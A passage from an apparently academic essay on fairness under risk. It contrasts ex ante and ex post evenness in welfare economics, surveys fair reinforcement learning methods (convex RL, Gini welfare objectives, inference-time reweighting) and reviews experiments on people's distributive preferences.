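Ann's gamble must be better than certainty, because she expects 2.01 from it and Bob is unaffected. Certainty must be better than the shared gamble, because both people expect only 1.99 from the shared gamble. So Ann's gamble must be better than the shared one. But the shared gamble gives a more even distribution on both heads and tails, with almost the same total, so anyone averse to inequality prefers it in both states. By dominance, Ann's gamble then cannot be better. Fleurbaey proves that the only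 way to avoid this contradiction while keeping dominance is essentially to use a weighted sum of expected totals. He thus reaches Harsanyi's conclusion from much weaker premises.

Rank weights reduce the problem. With the Gini's weights, Bob's total affects Ann's choice only when the gamble could change who is ahead, because otherwise her total keeps the same weight in every state. Fleurbaey shows that expected generalised Gini functions are the only continuous rankings that satisfy dominance, treat people alike, and respect people's expected totals whenever risk cannot change their order.

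The sum of square roots ranks Ann's options the same way regardless of Bob, but it always ranks the certain 2 first, against her own interest. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe the choice as one between three evils: irrationality, paternalism and non-separability. Ex ante evenness is irrational, a sum of concave functions is paternalistic, and the expected equal equivalent is non-separable. Counting missed chances as part of the outcome makes more criteria available, but Fleurbaey and colleagues find that the conflict remains.

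### Mixing the two kinds of evenness

Some economists consider both chances and outcomes when judging fairness. Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities*, use three policies to show why. In the first, two people share the same fate, either both winning or both losing. In the second, a coin flip picks one winner. In the third, the winner is fixed in advance. Ex ante evenness ranks the shared fate and the coin flip equally, while ex post evenness ranks the coin flip and the fixed winner equally. Many people would rank the coin flip strictly between the other two.

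Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler suggested averaging the two approaches. With $G$ for the Gini welfare function, which for two people puts 3/4 of the weight on the smaller total, and $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the score is

$$\alpha\,G(\mathbb{E}[X])+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[G(X)].$$

| Prospect (Ann, Bob) | Ex ante: $G(\mathbb{E}[X])$ | Ex post: $\mathbb{E}[G(X)]$ | Half of each |
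|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) for certain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shared fate: (4, 4) or (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coin: (4, 0) or (0, 4) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (4, 0) for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ex post column is also an example of Fleurbaey's criterion. Mongin and Pivato state that his criterion ranks a certain equal split above a shared fate with the same expected total, but under his formula the two are equally good.

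*On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, which contains this proposal, places the average in a wider family called min-of-means. The observer starts with several sets of weights, each covering every person in every state. A plan's score is its lowest weighted average across these sets. A plan that favours one person or state scores badly under the weights that favour the other.

Gajdos and Maurin ask which principles would force a compromise between the ex ante and ex post values. One of their axioms is a cautious form of dominance, under which a plan is better if it improves the distribution in every state and also improves every person's prospects. Another applies when people's incomes always stay in fixed proportions and only the common factor that multiplies them is uncertain. In that case, a better prospect for the factor makes the whole plan better. They also assume continuity,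 that more for everyone is better, and that rescaling all incomes does not change how plans rank. Together, these axioms imply that a plan's score lies strictly between its ex ante and ex post values whenever the two differ. The axioms do not fix the weights, which may vary from plan to plan.

In their opening example, workers in two sectors of equal size earn $1,000 a month without foreign trade. With trade, one sector still earns $1,000, while the other earns $1,500 or $600, depending on foreign demand. If both levels of demand are equally likely, the Gini welfare of trade is 1,012.5 ex ante and 912.5 ex post, compared with 1,000 for no trade. A weighted average of the two is higher with trade only if the ex ante part has more than seven eighths of the weight.

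Chew and Sagi proposed another mixed criterion in 2012. It takes a Gini-type average and adds a term for how closely people's outcomes move together. It can therefore rank a lottery in which everyone wins or loses together above a coin toss that picks one winner, and rank the coin toss above fixing the winner in advance.

Fleurbaey objects that mixing two criteria combines the faults of both. For example, the half-and-half score violates dominance because it gives the coin 1.5 and a certain (4.4, 0) only 1.1, although (4.4, 0) is better than either result of the coin. It also violates the Pareto principle because it ranks a certain 1.8 units each above the coin, although the coin gives each person an expected 2 units. Fleurbaey and colleagues add that such criteria are not separable over people or over states.

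A defender can reply that these consequences are intended. Valuing fair chances means being willing to give up a little in every outcome to get them, and valuing even results means being willing to turn down a gamble that both people like. The objection is most damaging to someone who adopts a mixed criterion to avoid choosing between the two principles, since the criterion fully respects neither. A reinforcement learning agent faces a further problem, because whenever $\alpha$ is above zero, the score includes the ex ante term, which no reward can express.

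### The same dispute in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train agents to be fair have faced the same choice, mostly without reference to the economists. In 2020, Umer Siddique and colleagues had agents maximise a generalised Gini function of people's expected returns, which favours ex ante evenness. Fan and colleagues instead calculated welfare within each run and maximised its expected value. Their example, which is close to Diamond's, compares a policy that yields (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability to one that always yields slightly less than (0.5, 0.5). The first policy has the higher geometric mean of expected returns, even though the geometric mean of returns is zero in every one of its runs.

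*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* takes the opposite side. It argues that expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness, because the welfare function is nonlinear, and that an agent must therefore maximise the welfare of expected returns. The argument does not hold as it stands. For a concave welfare function $W$ and returns $G$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[W(G)]\le W(\mathbb{E}[G]).$$

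A policy with an expected welfare of 4 therefore has a welfare of expected returns of at least 4, but a policy can have a welfare of expected returns of 4 and an expected welfare below 4.

A better argument for the same conclusion is that expected welfare does not depend on whether the same person is ahead in every run. A policy that gives Ann 5 and Bob 3 in every run has the same expected welfare as one that flips a coin each run to decide who gets 5 and who gets 3. Over a hundred runs with the same two people, the first policy gives Ann 500 and Bob 300, while the second gives them about 400 each. The welfare of expected returns differs between the two policies.

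However, the paper's method is suited to fair outcomes, because the running totals it adds to the state help an agent even things out within a run. Maximizing the welfare of expected returns doesn't require these totals. That welfare depends only on the occupancy measure, and a policy that knows the current state and the time can reach any occupancy measure that a policy with a longer memory can.

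The choice also affects which algorithms work. Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026), in *Fair Prophets*, study a decision-maker who has one unit of budget to divide among $n$ people, who arrive one at a time. Each person has a random value for a share of the budget. The decision-maker sees this value when the person arrives and must fix that person's share at once. The benchmark is a "prophet" who knows all the values in advance. Welfare is Atkinson's equivalent, with inequality aversion $\varepsilon$.

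| Aversion to inequality | Guaranteed share of the prophet's score, ex ante | Guaranteed share of the prophet's score, ex post |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | at least 0.193 |
| $\varepsilon=1$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| $\varepsilon$ above 1 | 1/2 | $1/n$ |

These guarantees assume that the decision-maker knows the probability distributions of the values. The prophet used as the benchmark maximises a different score in each column, so a higher number does not mean that people fare better. The relevant comparison is how each guarantee changes with $\varepsilon$. For even expectations, good and bad luck can cancel out across runs, and the guarantee is the same at every level of aversion. For even results, the decision-maker has to keep enough budget for people whose values are still unknown, and at high aversion no method guarantees more than giving everyone the same share. The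 exception at $\varepsilon=1$ arises because the score there is a geometric mean. The geometric mean of shares times values is the geometric mean of the shares multiplied by that of the values, so equal shares are best whatever the values turn out to be.

If the decision-maker has only past samples instead of the distributions, then for even expectations, on the order of $n\log n$ samples per person are enough for some fixed guarantee when $0 < \varepsilon \le 1$. When $\varepsilon > 1$, no finite number of samples improves on $1/n$, because the samples may not reveal which person needs almost the whole budget.

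Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, find a similar split when people report where they live and a planner places one facility. The planner wants to keep the largest distance small, using a rule under which nobody can lower their own expected distance by lying. Suppose people live along a road between −1 and 1, with someone at each end. If a coin places the facility at one end or the other, a person at $x$ expects to travel

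$$\tfrac12(x+1)+\tfrac12(1-x)=1,$$

wherever $x$ is. No rule can make the largest expected distance smaller, because the distances of the two people at the ends always add up to at least 2. So the coin is perfect ex ante. Ex post it is as bad as letting one person decide, since someone always has to travel the full distance of 2. The best truthful rule for the expected largest distance is a different one, and in the worst case its result is 1.5 times the ideal.

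In two dimensions the ex ante goal is still easier. A rule that picks a random corner of a randomly rotated box around the reported locations stays within 1.598 times the ideal ex ante, while no truthful rule can guarantee better than about 1.605 times the ideal ex post. This advantage disappears as the number of dimensions grows, because the best possible guarantee for both goals approaches 2. The planner can also achieve a guarantee of 2 by always placing the facility at the home of one person chosen in advance.

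## Optimising evenness directly when no reward expresses it

No reward can express a preference for people to have equal chances, but an agent can still learn to act on that preference. The preference is a concave function of the occupancy measure, and concave functions are among the easiest to maximise. The field is called convex reinforcement learning because maximising a concave function is the same as minimising its negative, which is convex.

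### Why small improvements are enough

Let $m(s,a)$ be the occupancy measure for pairs of state and action. The agent can be in a state only because the run started there or because it has just moved there, so for every state $s$

$$\sum_a m(s,a)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,m(s',a').$$

Here $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $P(s\mid s',a')$ is the probability of moving there from $s'$ after action $a'$. These equations are linear, so any mixture of two solutions is also a solution, which makes the set of attainable occupancy measures convex. Every non-negative solution is the occupancy measure of some policy. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula for this policy, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $m(s,a)$ divided by the sum of $m(s,a')$ over all actions $a'$.

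Suppose a policy gives people expected totals $x$, and another policy with totals $x^*$ has higher welfare. If the agent follows the better policy in a share $\lambda$ of its runs, welfare is at least $(1-\lambda)W(x)+\lambda W(x^*)$ because $W$ is concave. This is more than $W(x)$ for any $\lambda > 0$, so a search that only looks for small improvements of this kind cannot get stuck below the best policy.

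### The gradient as a temporary reward

The basic method is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which Hazan and colleagues used for entropy. Applied to evenness among people, it repeats four steps:

1. Estimate each person's expected total under the current policy.
2. Calculate how much welfare would rise with one more unit for each person, and make that the reward for helping them.
3. Find the best policy for this reward with an ordinary learning algorithm.
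4. Mix that policy into the current one.

Take the agent that helps Ann or Bob at each of ten steps, and let welfare be $\ln x_A+\ln x_B$. An extra unit for someone with an expected total of $x$ is worth about $1/x$. If the current policy gives expected totals of (8, 2), the temporary rewards are 0.125 for helping Ann and 0.5 for helping Bob. The best response is to help only Bob, for totals of (0, 10). Giving this policy a weight of $\lambda$ in the mixture leads to

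$$(8-8\lambda,\;2+8\lambda).$$

Welfare is highest at $\lambda=3/8$, where the totals are (5, 5).

At (5, 5) both temporary rewards are 0.2, so every policy earns 2. The reward no longer favours the even policy, and an agent trained on it from scratch might learn to help only Ann. The repeated updating and mixing makes the result even.

The temporary reward also bounds how far the current policy's welfare can be below the optimum. At (8, 2), the best response earns 5 and the current policy earns $0.125\times8+0.5\times2=2$. Because welfare is concave, no policy can improve on the current one by more than the difference, 3, though the true shortfall is only 0.45. At (5, 5) the difference is zero, which proves that the policy is optimal.

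If the designer doesn't know the best mixing weight, a plain average of all the policies so far also works. Starting from (8, 2), the average moves to (4, 6), (6, 4), (4.5, 5.5) and (5.6, 4.4), and after 100 policies it is (4.98, 5.02). But every policy after the first helps only Ann or only Bob, so a designer who keeps just the latest one gets the least even result possible.

### One coin per run or one per step

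To carry out a mixture, the agent can choose one of the policies at random before each run and follow it to the end. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) defines its mixture policy this way. The agent can also convert the mixture's occupancy measure into a single policy that randomises at every step.

Suppose the first policy in the example helps Ann exactly eight times in every run. With one draw per run, five eighths of the runs end at (8, 2) and three eighths at (0, 10). The conversion formula instead gives a fair coin toss at every step. Both methods give expected totals of (5, 5), but the worse-off person receives 1.25 units on average with one draw per run, compared with about 3.77 with a coin toss at every step and 5 with alternation. A welfare function of expected totals assigns the same value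 to all three, so a designer who also cares about individual runs can choose alternation without lowering that value.

The conversion must account for how often each policy reaches each state. Hazan and colleagues showed in their work on entropy that just averaging the action probabilities can give a different occupancy measure. The visit frequencies are hard to estimate in a large environment, and drawing one policy per run is easier.

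### A game between the agent and its reward

Zahavy and colleagues describe the method as a game. For the sum of logarithms, it rests on the identity

$$\ln x_A+\ln x_B=\min_{r_A,r_B>0}\left[r_Ax_A+r_Bx_B-\ln r_A-\ln r_B-2\right].$$

The minimum is at $r_A=1/x_A$ and $r_B=1/x_B$, the temporary rewards from before. One player chooses a policy to make the expression in brackets large, and the other chooses rewards to make it small. For fixed rewards, the first player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

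At the solution, both rewards are 0.2 and the totals are (5, 5). Helping only Ann would do equally well against these fixed rewards. But the second player could then push the expression down without limit by raising the reward for Bob, since the agent earns nothing from that reward while Bob receives no help. Similarly, always playing rock in rock, paper, scissors does as well as any other strategy against an opponent who plays at random, but loses to one who adapts.

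Zahavy and colleagues use the general result that, in such games, the average policy falls short of the best possible score by at most the sum of the two players' regrets. A player's regret is how much worse it has done on average than it would have with the best fixed choice in hindsight. With common algorithms, both regrets shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. If the policy player solves its problem fully in each round and the reward player uses the gradient at the average so far, the game becomes the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. The policy player can instead make one learning update per round, which in the paper's analysis reduces the data needed for an error of $\epsilon$ from the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ to $1/\epsilon^2$. Both figures assume that the reward player is given the true occupancy measure, which in practice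 has to be estimated from runs.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* claims that any algorithm that solves ordinary reward problems can also solve convex MDPs (Markov decision processes) if it is run repeatedly with changing rewards. The title is easy to misread as a claim about one fixed reward, but the paper proves that, for some processes and goals, no stationary reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the goal. Every reward has at least one optimal policy that involves no randomness, whereas a goal such as high entropy may have none. The method still needs the separate rewards that Vamplew and colleagues call for, because whoever sets the temporary rewards has to know Ann's and Bob's totals separately.

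The convergence results also assume that the temporary rewards are bounded. The sum of logarithms violates this, since the reward for helping someone with an expected total of zero would be infinite. Using $\ln(x+1)$ instead limits that reward to 1, but the ranking then depends on the unit in which the designer measures help.

The same approach can handle guarantees, such as the hospital manager's promise of at least 40 expected appointments a week for the poorer district. The reward player adds a bonus for each appointment there, raising it while the expected number is below 40 and lowering it while the number is above 40. A goal that isn't concave, such as the number of people whose expected total reaches a minimum, is harder to optimise. For such a goal, the game gives a lower and an upper bound on the best possible score, but the bounds may be far apart.

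### Changing the policy in small steps

Many learning algorithms, including Q-learning, rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* that this equation fails when the goal is a nonlinear function of the occupancy measure. The value of a unit for Bob then depends on everything else the policy does, including in other runs.

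They adjust the policy directly instead. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters and $J_i(\theta)$ for person $i$'s expected total. For a welfare function of these totals, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta W(J(\theta))=\sum_i\frac{\partial W}{\partial J_i}\,\nabla_\theta J_i(\theta).$$

Each update is thus an ordinary policy-gradient step with the temporary reward. Suppose the agent helps Bob with probability $p=0.2$ at each step. If the reward is 0.5 for helping Bob and 0.125 otherwise, expected return rises with $p$ at a rate of $10\times(0.5-0.125)=3.75$, and a step size of 0.05 moves $p$ to 0.39. The agent then recalculates the rewards as 0.26 and 0.16, the rate drops to 0.95, and the next step moves $p$ to 0.43. The updates shrink towards zero as $p$ approaches one half. The agent ends up with a single randomised policy and does not need to store earlier ones.

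For a goal such as entropy, the derivative has one entry per state, so estimating every entry is slow in a large environment. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using the game form to estimate the gradient from sampled runs. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Evenness among people is simpler because it needs only one estimated total per person.

Welfare is generally not concave in $\theta$, so small steps might not lead to the best policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that they do if policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one and close occupancy measures belong to close policies. Both conditions hold when the policy has a separate entry for every state and action and a run can start in any state, but they are not guaranteed for a neural network. If some smoothness conditions also hold, the shortfall after $t$ steps is at most proportional to $1/t$. It shrinks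 exponentially if the goal is strongly concave in the occupancy measure. Evenness of expected totals usually isn't strongly concave, because many occupancy measures produce the same set of totals.

The experiments used Frozen Lake, a small grid world with holes in the ice. The estimated gradients converged towards the true gradients, and the agent trained for entropy covered the grid better than one that moved at random. None of the experiments tested fairness between people.

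### The Gini as a worst case

Generalised Gini functions have a form that makes them especially convenient. Because they give the larger weights to the smaller totals, any other way of assigning the same weights gives a higher or equal sum, so

$$W(x)=\min_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^n w_{\sigma(i)}\,x_i,$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all the ways of assigning the weights to people. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, totals of (8, 2) give 6.5 or 3.5, and the score is 3.5.

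When the designer knows how the process works, this turns the problem into a linear program. The program chooses an occupancy measure $m$ and a number $z$, and makes $z$ as large as possible while keeping it at or below the weighted sum for every assignment. For Ann and Bob the conditions are

$$z\le\tfrac34x_A+\tfrac14x_B,\qquad z\le\tfrac14x_A+\tfrac34x_B,\qquad x_A+x_B=10.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $2z\le10$, so $z$ is at most 5, and only (5, 5) reaches it.

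With 16 people there are about 21 trillion assignments, but the program doesn't have to list them. The sum of the $k$ smallest totals equals

$$S_k(x)=\max_t\left[kt-\sum_{i=1}^n\max(t-x_i,0)\right],$$

and the Gini score is the sum of $(w_k-w_{k+1})S_k(x)$ over all $k$, with $w_{n+1}=0$. Written this way, the program needs on the order of $n^2$ extra inequalities, a few hundred for 16 people.

Gradient methods have more trouble with the Gini score than with logarithms because the Gini score has a kink where two people's totals are equal. When Ann has 5.01 and Bob has 4.99, the temporary rewards are 1/4 for Ann and 3/4 for Bob, and they swap when the totals do. The rewards never settle as the totals become equal, so the agent has to shrink its steps to stop overshooting.

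The formula also connects fairness with caution about the reward. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train an agent to maximise its score on whichever goal in a set it does worst on. If the set contains every assignment of the Gini weights to people, that lowest score is exactly the Gini score. An agent that maximises the Gini score therefore behaves as if an opponent will assign the weights after seeing how much it helped each person.

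### Tests with neural networks

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, pursued this goal in problems too large for linear programming. They adapted three standard algorithms: DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly. The adapted A2C and PPO estimate each user's expected total, sort the users by it, and weight each user's gradient by rank. The adapted DQN estimates each action's value for each user separately and chooses the action whose estimates have the highest Gini score. They acknowledge that this DQN optimises the expected Gini score, which is a lower bound on the Gini score of expected totals.

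They tested the algorithms in three simulations:

| Simulation | What the agent controls | Users | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species conservation | Measures to protect sea otters and the abalone they eat | 2 species | 50 |
| Traffic lights | The signals at an eight-lane intersection | 4 roads | 50 |
| Data centre | The bandwidth given to each computer | 16 computers | 20 |

In each simulation, the Gini versions had higher Gini scores than the originals and less variation between users relative to the average. In the conservation problem, however, the standard algorithms achieved a higher combined density of animals, but also a much larger gap between the two species' densities. In the traffic problem, the Gini versions had longer average waits, though Siddique and colleagues describe the loss as limited. The adapted PPO had the best Gini score on traffic, while the adapted DQN did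 well only in the simpler conservation problem.

Agents trained for the Gini predictably scored higher on it than agents trained for the plain sum. The tests are more useful as evidence that the method works with neural networks and up to 16 users. Each user counted half as much as the next worse-off one, so with 16 users the four worst-off held 94 per cent of the weight. The results therefore provide little evidence about milder forms of the Gini.

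An agent that ignores the past when it replans can abandon a fair plan halfway through. Suppose it intends to help Ann for five steps and then Bob for five. If it replans at the sixth step and counts only future help, it will split the remaining steps evenly, leaving Ann with about 7.5 steps of help and Bob with 2.5. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example in which the agent has already collected (10, 0) and can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). With Gini weights of 0.8 on the smaller amount and 0.2 on the larger, adding (5, 5) scores better by 5 to 2 if only future rewards count, but adding (0, 10) scores better by 10 to 7 once past rewards are included.

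Their remedy is to add running totals to the state. This helps an algorithm that chooses each action based on its forecasts, and it helps with evenness within a run. Running totals are not strictly necessary for making expected totals even, because the 2020 paper by Siddique and colleagues proves that some policy without memory is always optimal if it may randomise.

The 2026 paper trains one network to produce a range of policies, so that users can choose weights after training. It argues that the fairest policy is always in a standard set of candidates, the policies that are best for some fixed weighted sum. This is true only if the set includes randomised policies and policies tied for best. Suppose the agent has three deterministic policies, with totals of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). No weighted sum favours (4, 4), yet with a weight of 3/4 on the smaller total and 1/4 on the larger,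 its Gini score is 4 and the others score 2.5. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two gives expected totals of (5, 5), which score 5, higher than any of the three.

The experiments compared three new methods with three existing ones that learn many policies but do not aim for fairness. They covered the conservation problem, a grid with three kinds of resources, and an online shop advertising seven products, with five training runs each. The new methods had the highest Gini scores in all three environments. The paper also reports hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible trade-offs a set of policies covers. The best new method combines running totals with random actions.

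| Problem | Best new method | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation (in units of $10^4$) | 2.91 ± 0.20 | 2.82 ± 0.03 |
| Resources ($10^5$) | 24.40 ± 2.22 | 17.51 ± 3.73 |
| Advertising ($10^9$) | 10.62 ± 2.45 | 10.55 ± 1.96 |

Only the difference for resources is larger than the variation between runs. Still, the results suggest that aiming for fairness doesn't have to narrow the range of available policies. They don't show that these methods outperform other fair methods, because the paper doesn't compare them with Lorenz Condition Networks, which it describes as designed for fairness.

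### Making a finished policy fairer

Retraining is expensive, and a designer may want to make an existing agent fairer without it. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* leaves the trained policy $\pi$ unchanged and reweights its action probabilities as it runs:

$$\pi'(a\mid s,x)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,x,a)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the list of running totals, and $Q$ is a small network's forecast of how much welfare will rise after action $a$. The network learns from recorded runs of the old policy, with some random actions added. A smaller $\beta$ gives fairness more influence.

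Suppose the old policy helps Ann with probability 0.9 and Bob with probability 0.1, and the forecast for helping Bob is 1 higher than the forecast for helping Ann. At $\beta=0.5$ the odds of helping Bob grow by a factor of $e^2\approx7.4$, which raises the probability to 45 per cent. But if the old policy helps Bob only once in a thousand steps, the same correction raises the probability to only 0.7 per cent. The method works best when the old policy already takes the fair actions reasonably often.

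The results vary between problems. In the conservation simulation, reweighting produced the most even populations and the largest minimum population of any method. In the harvesting simulation, an agent gathers four crops that regrow at different rates on a 10-by-10 grid. The table shows the average total harvest over five training runs, with the smallest single-crop harvest in brackets.

| Algorithm | Trained for the total | Reweighted afterwards | Trained for the Gini |
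|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 (0.01) | 804 (0.03) | 483 (52.12) |
| A2C | 600 (0.01) | 695 (0.02) | 614 (0.00) |
| DQN | 530 (0.09) | 639 (0.22) | 619 (0.05) |

Reweighting raised the total by about 15 per cent for PPO, which suggests that the original policy was far from the best even for the objective it was trained on. The worst-off crop still received almost nothing. Only PPO trained for the Gini gave that crop a substantial harvest, and the total was 31 per cent lower. Training for the Gini failed with A2C and DQN, so a fair objective produces a fair agent only if the learning algorithm can find policies that achieve it.

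### What the newer guarantees assume

Milosevic and Scherf argue that nonlinear goals add little difficulty for the kind of algorithm used with neural networks. Methods such as PPO already improve a policy in small steps, aiming for a good local optimum. Near the current policy, any differentiable goal is approximately linear, with its gradient as the reward, so the same steps still make sense. Q-learning does not carry over in this way because it looks for the best policy under a fixed reward. The argument gives designers a reason to try existing software, but it does not guarantee more than a local optimum. The paper's illustration is a 5-by-5 grid world.

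Lin and colleagues prove stronger results for large environments. Their algorithm finds a mixture of policies within $\epsilon$ of the best, using on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ runs if it collects new data for every update. If it reuses old data, it needs only about $1/\epsilon^2$ runs, but the result has an additional error that depends on the class of policies. The main version assumes that the transition probabilities depend on known features of the states and actions through an unknown matrix of moderate size.

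Their conditions on the goal exclude most measures of evenness over a run. The goal has to be a sum of separate functions, one for each time step, whereas the logarithm of Ann's expected total combines all the steps. A goal that fits is the sum, over steps, of

$$\ln(p_{A,t}+\tau)+\ln(p_{B,t}+\tau),$$

where $p_{A,t}$ and $p_{B,t}$ are Ann's and Bob's chances of receiving help at step $t$ and $\tau$ is a small positive constant. This rewards equal chances at every step. A fresh coin and a single coin at the start both get the highest possible score, while alternation gets the lowest, although it gives both people the same total in every run.

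Liu and colleagues' simpler algorithm instead assumes that the score is strongly concave in the parameter the opponent controls. The Gini score is linear, not strongly concave, in the weights, so the guarantee covers it only if a smoothing term is added. Their second algorithm does not require concavity but is guaranteed to reach only an approximate stationary point, where small changes no longer help much. They prove convergence to the best policy only for small, fully known processes.

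### Easier to express, harder to achieve

A reward with memory can express evenness within each run, but finding the best policy is usually harder than for even expectations, and in general NP-hard.

In the example where parcels of different sizes must each go to Ann or Bob, the agent can equalise the expected totals by tossing a fair coin for each parcel, without looking at its size. Equalising the totals in every run requires splitting the parcels into two groups with the same total size, which is a hard problem.

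When the goal is even expectations, the objective is a nonlinear function of the occupancy measure, but the measure doesn't have to include a record of who has received what. When the goal is even results, the score is linear in the occupancy measure, which must then have a separate entry for every possible list of running totals.

An agent can also pursue a weighted average of the two, like the half-and-half Gini score of Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler. Its reward at each step uses the same weights to add the temporary reward for people's expected totals to the change in the current run's score. The designer has to keep updating the first part during training, and the agent still has to remember everyone's running total for the second.

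## What people choose when asked to share

An agent can pursue even chances, even results or a weighted average of the two, but the designer has to find out which of these options people want. If people cared only about the total, an ordinary reward would be enough. Economists have studied what people want using questionnaires and experiments in which people divide real money. Choices between divisions that involve no chance can show whether someone's preferences are linear in people's totals, but an experiment has to involve chance to distinguish a concern for even chances (ex ante) from a concern for even results (ex post).

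### The transfer principle in the classroom

In the best-known questionnaires, Amiel and Cowell (1999, *Thinking About Inequality*) asked students in several countries whether they agreed with the economists' axioms. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021, *Empirical research on ethical preferences*) report the answers of 620 students in Bonn, Koblenz, Stockholm, London and Tel Aviv. The students compared two economic programmes for an imaginary country of otherwise identical people. One question compared incomes of (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) with (1, 5, 6, 10, 13). The second list differs from the first by a transfer of one unit from the third person to the second, so the transfer principle ranks it higher. Later questions stated the principles in words, and students could then change their earlier answers.

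Only 47 per cent of respondents agreed with the transfer principle when the question used numbers, and 33 per cent when it used words. Just over half agreed with monotonicity, the principle that a gain for one person is an improvement if nobody else loses (54 per cent with numbers and 55 per cent with words).

The students cared about distribution, since almost all of them approved of a transfer from the richest person to the poorest. Many disliked the transfer in the example, probably because it leaves the poorest person further behind, with the gap to the next person growing from 3 to 4. Schokkaert and Tarroux conclude that these students also reject separability, because they judge a transfer between two people by its effect on the position of a third. A separable rule could produce both answers, but it would be a strange one, because an extra unit would have to be worth more to someone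 with 6 than to someone with 4, but also worth more to someone with 1 than to someone with 12.

The answers are evidence against the standard concave measures, but they don't support a linear reward, which treats every transfer between equally weighted people as neutral. They provide no evidence about ex ante or ex post evenness because the questions involve no risk.

People often violate the transfer principle even when real money is at stake. Stefan Traub and colleagues had 252 students in Hannover rank twelve distributions among five people, some as outside planners whose own pay did not depend on the ranking. The planners followed the transfer principle in 62 per cent of the relevant comparisons and a version of monotonicity in 83 per cent. Of the seven distributions with a mean of 30, the planners on average ranked (20, 25, 30, 35, 40) first and perfect equality fifth. Overall, they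 preferred the two distributions with the highest minimum, which also had means above 30.

### The total, the worst-off and equality

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked 176 economics students to divide tokens with an anonymous partner, eight or eleven times each. The value of a token varied between decisions. In one, it was worth one point to the student who kept it and two to the partner. Each point was worth ten cents, and the experimenters paid out one decision chosen at random.

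This design tests linearity well because someone who trades one person's gain against another's at a fixed rate will keep everything or give everything away, unless they value both options equally.

| Behaviour | Exact fit | Closest fit, all students |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 22.7% | 47.2% |
| Equalise the two payoffs | 14.2% | 30.4% |
| Give each token to whoever gains more from it | 6.2% | 22.4% |

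The first row is linear with zero weight on the partner, the second is maximin, and the third is linear with equal weights on both people. The remaining 57 per cent fitted no row exactly. Even so, for all but three of the 176 students, some well-behaved utility function came close to explaining every choice.

Much of this variation is in how much people will give up for a stranger, which a designer does not need to know if the agent divides help among others. In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) added a third person to observe how someone trades off the payoffs of two other people. *Distinguishing Social Preferences from Preferences for Altruism* reports that people also differ widely in how they make this trade-off.

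A cleaner case is an experiment by Hong and colleagues, in which planners divided money between two other people at twenty different rates of exchange. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that only about a fifth of the planners put equality ahead of efficiency. But they draw the line between the two at a logarithmic welfare function, and the median planner was close to it, so a planner can put efficiency first and still have a welfare function that is far from linear. If both people carry the same fixed weight, the median estimate corresponds to an Atkinson aversion of about 0.83. With nine units for Ann and one for Bob, an extra unit would then be worth about six times as much to Bob as to Ann.

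Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, tried to separate three motives that usually favor the same choice. They asked 586 students in introductory economics courses in Berlin to choose one of three ways to divide money between themselves and two other people. Two of the games, with 30 students each, are especially informative. The amounts are in German marks.

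| Game | Person 1, chooser, person 3 | Total | Smallest amount | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser is richest | (11, 12, 2) | 25 | 2 | 27% |
| | (8, 12, 3) | 23 | 3 | 20% |
| | (5, 12, 4) | 21 | 4 | 53% |
| Chooser is poorest | (14, 4, 5) | 23 | 4 | 60% |
| | (11, 4, 6) | 21 | 4 | 7% |
| | (8, 4, 7) | 19 | 4 | 33% |

In the first game, just over half of the participants accepted a total four marks lower to raise the smallest amount by two. In the second game, the smallest amount was fixed, and most chose the largest total even though it put person 1 furthest ahead. Across all the games, the total and the smallest amount explained most choices, and two well-known measures of inequality explained little more.

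Engelmann and Strobel present this as evidence against inequality aversion, but it doesn't support a linear reward. The total plus a multiple of the smallest amount is a generalised Gini function that gives extra weight to the lowest rank and equal weight to the others. No Markov reward can express that function when the agent's choices determine who is worst off.

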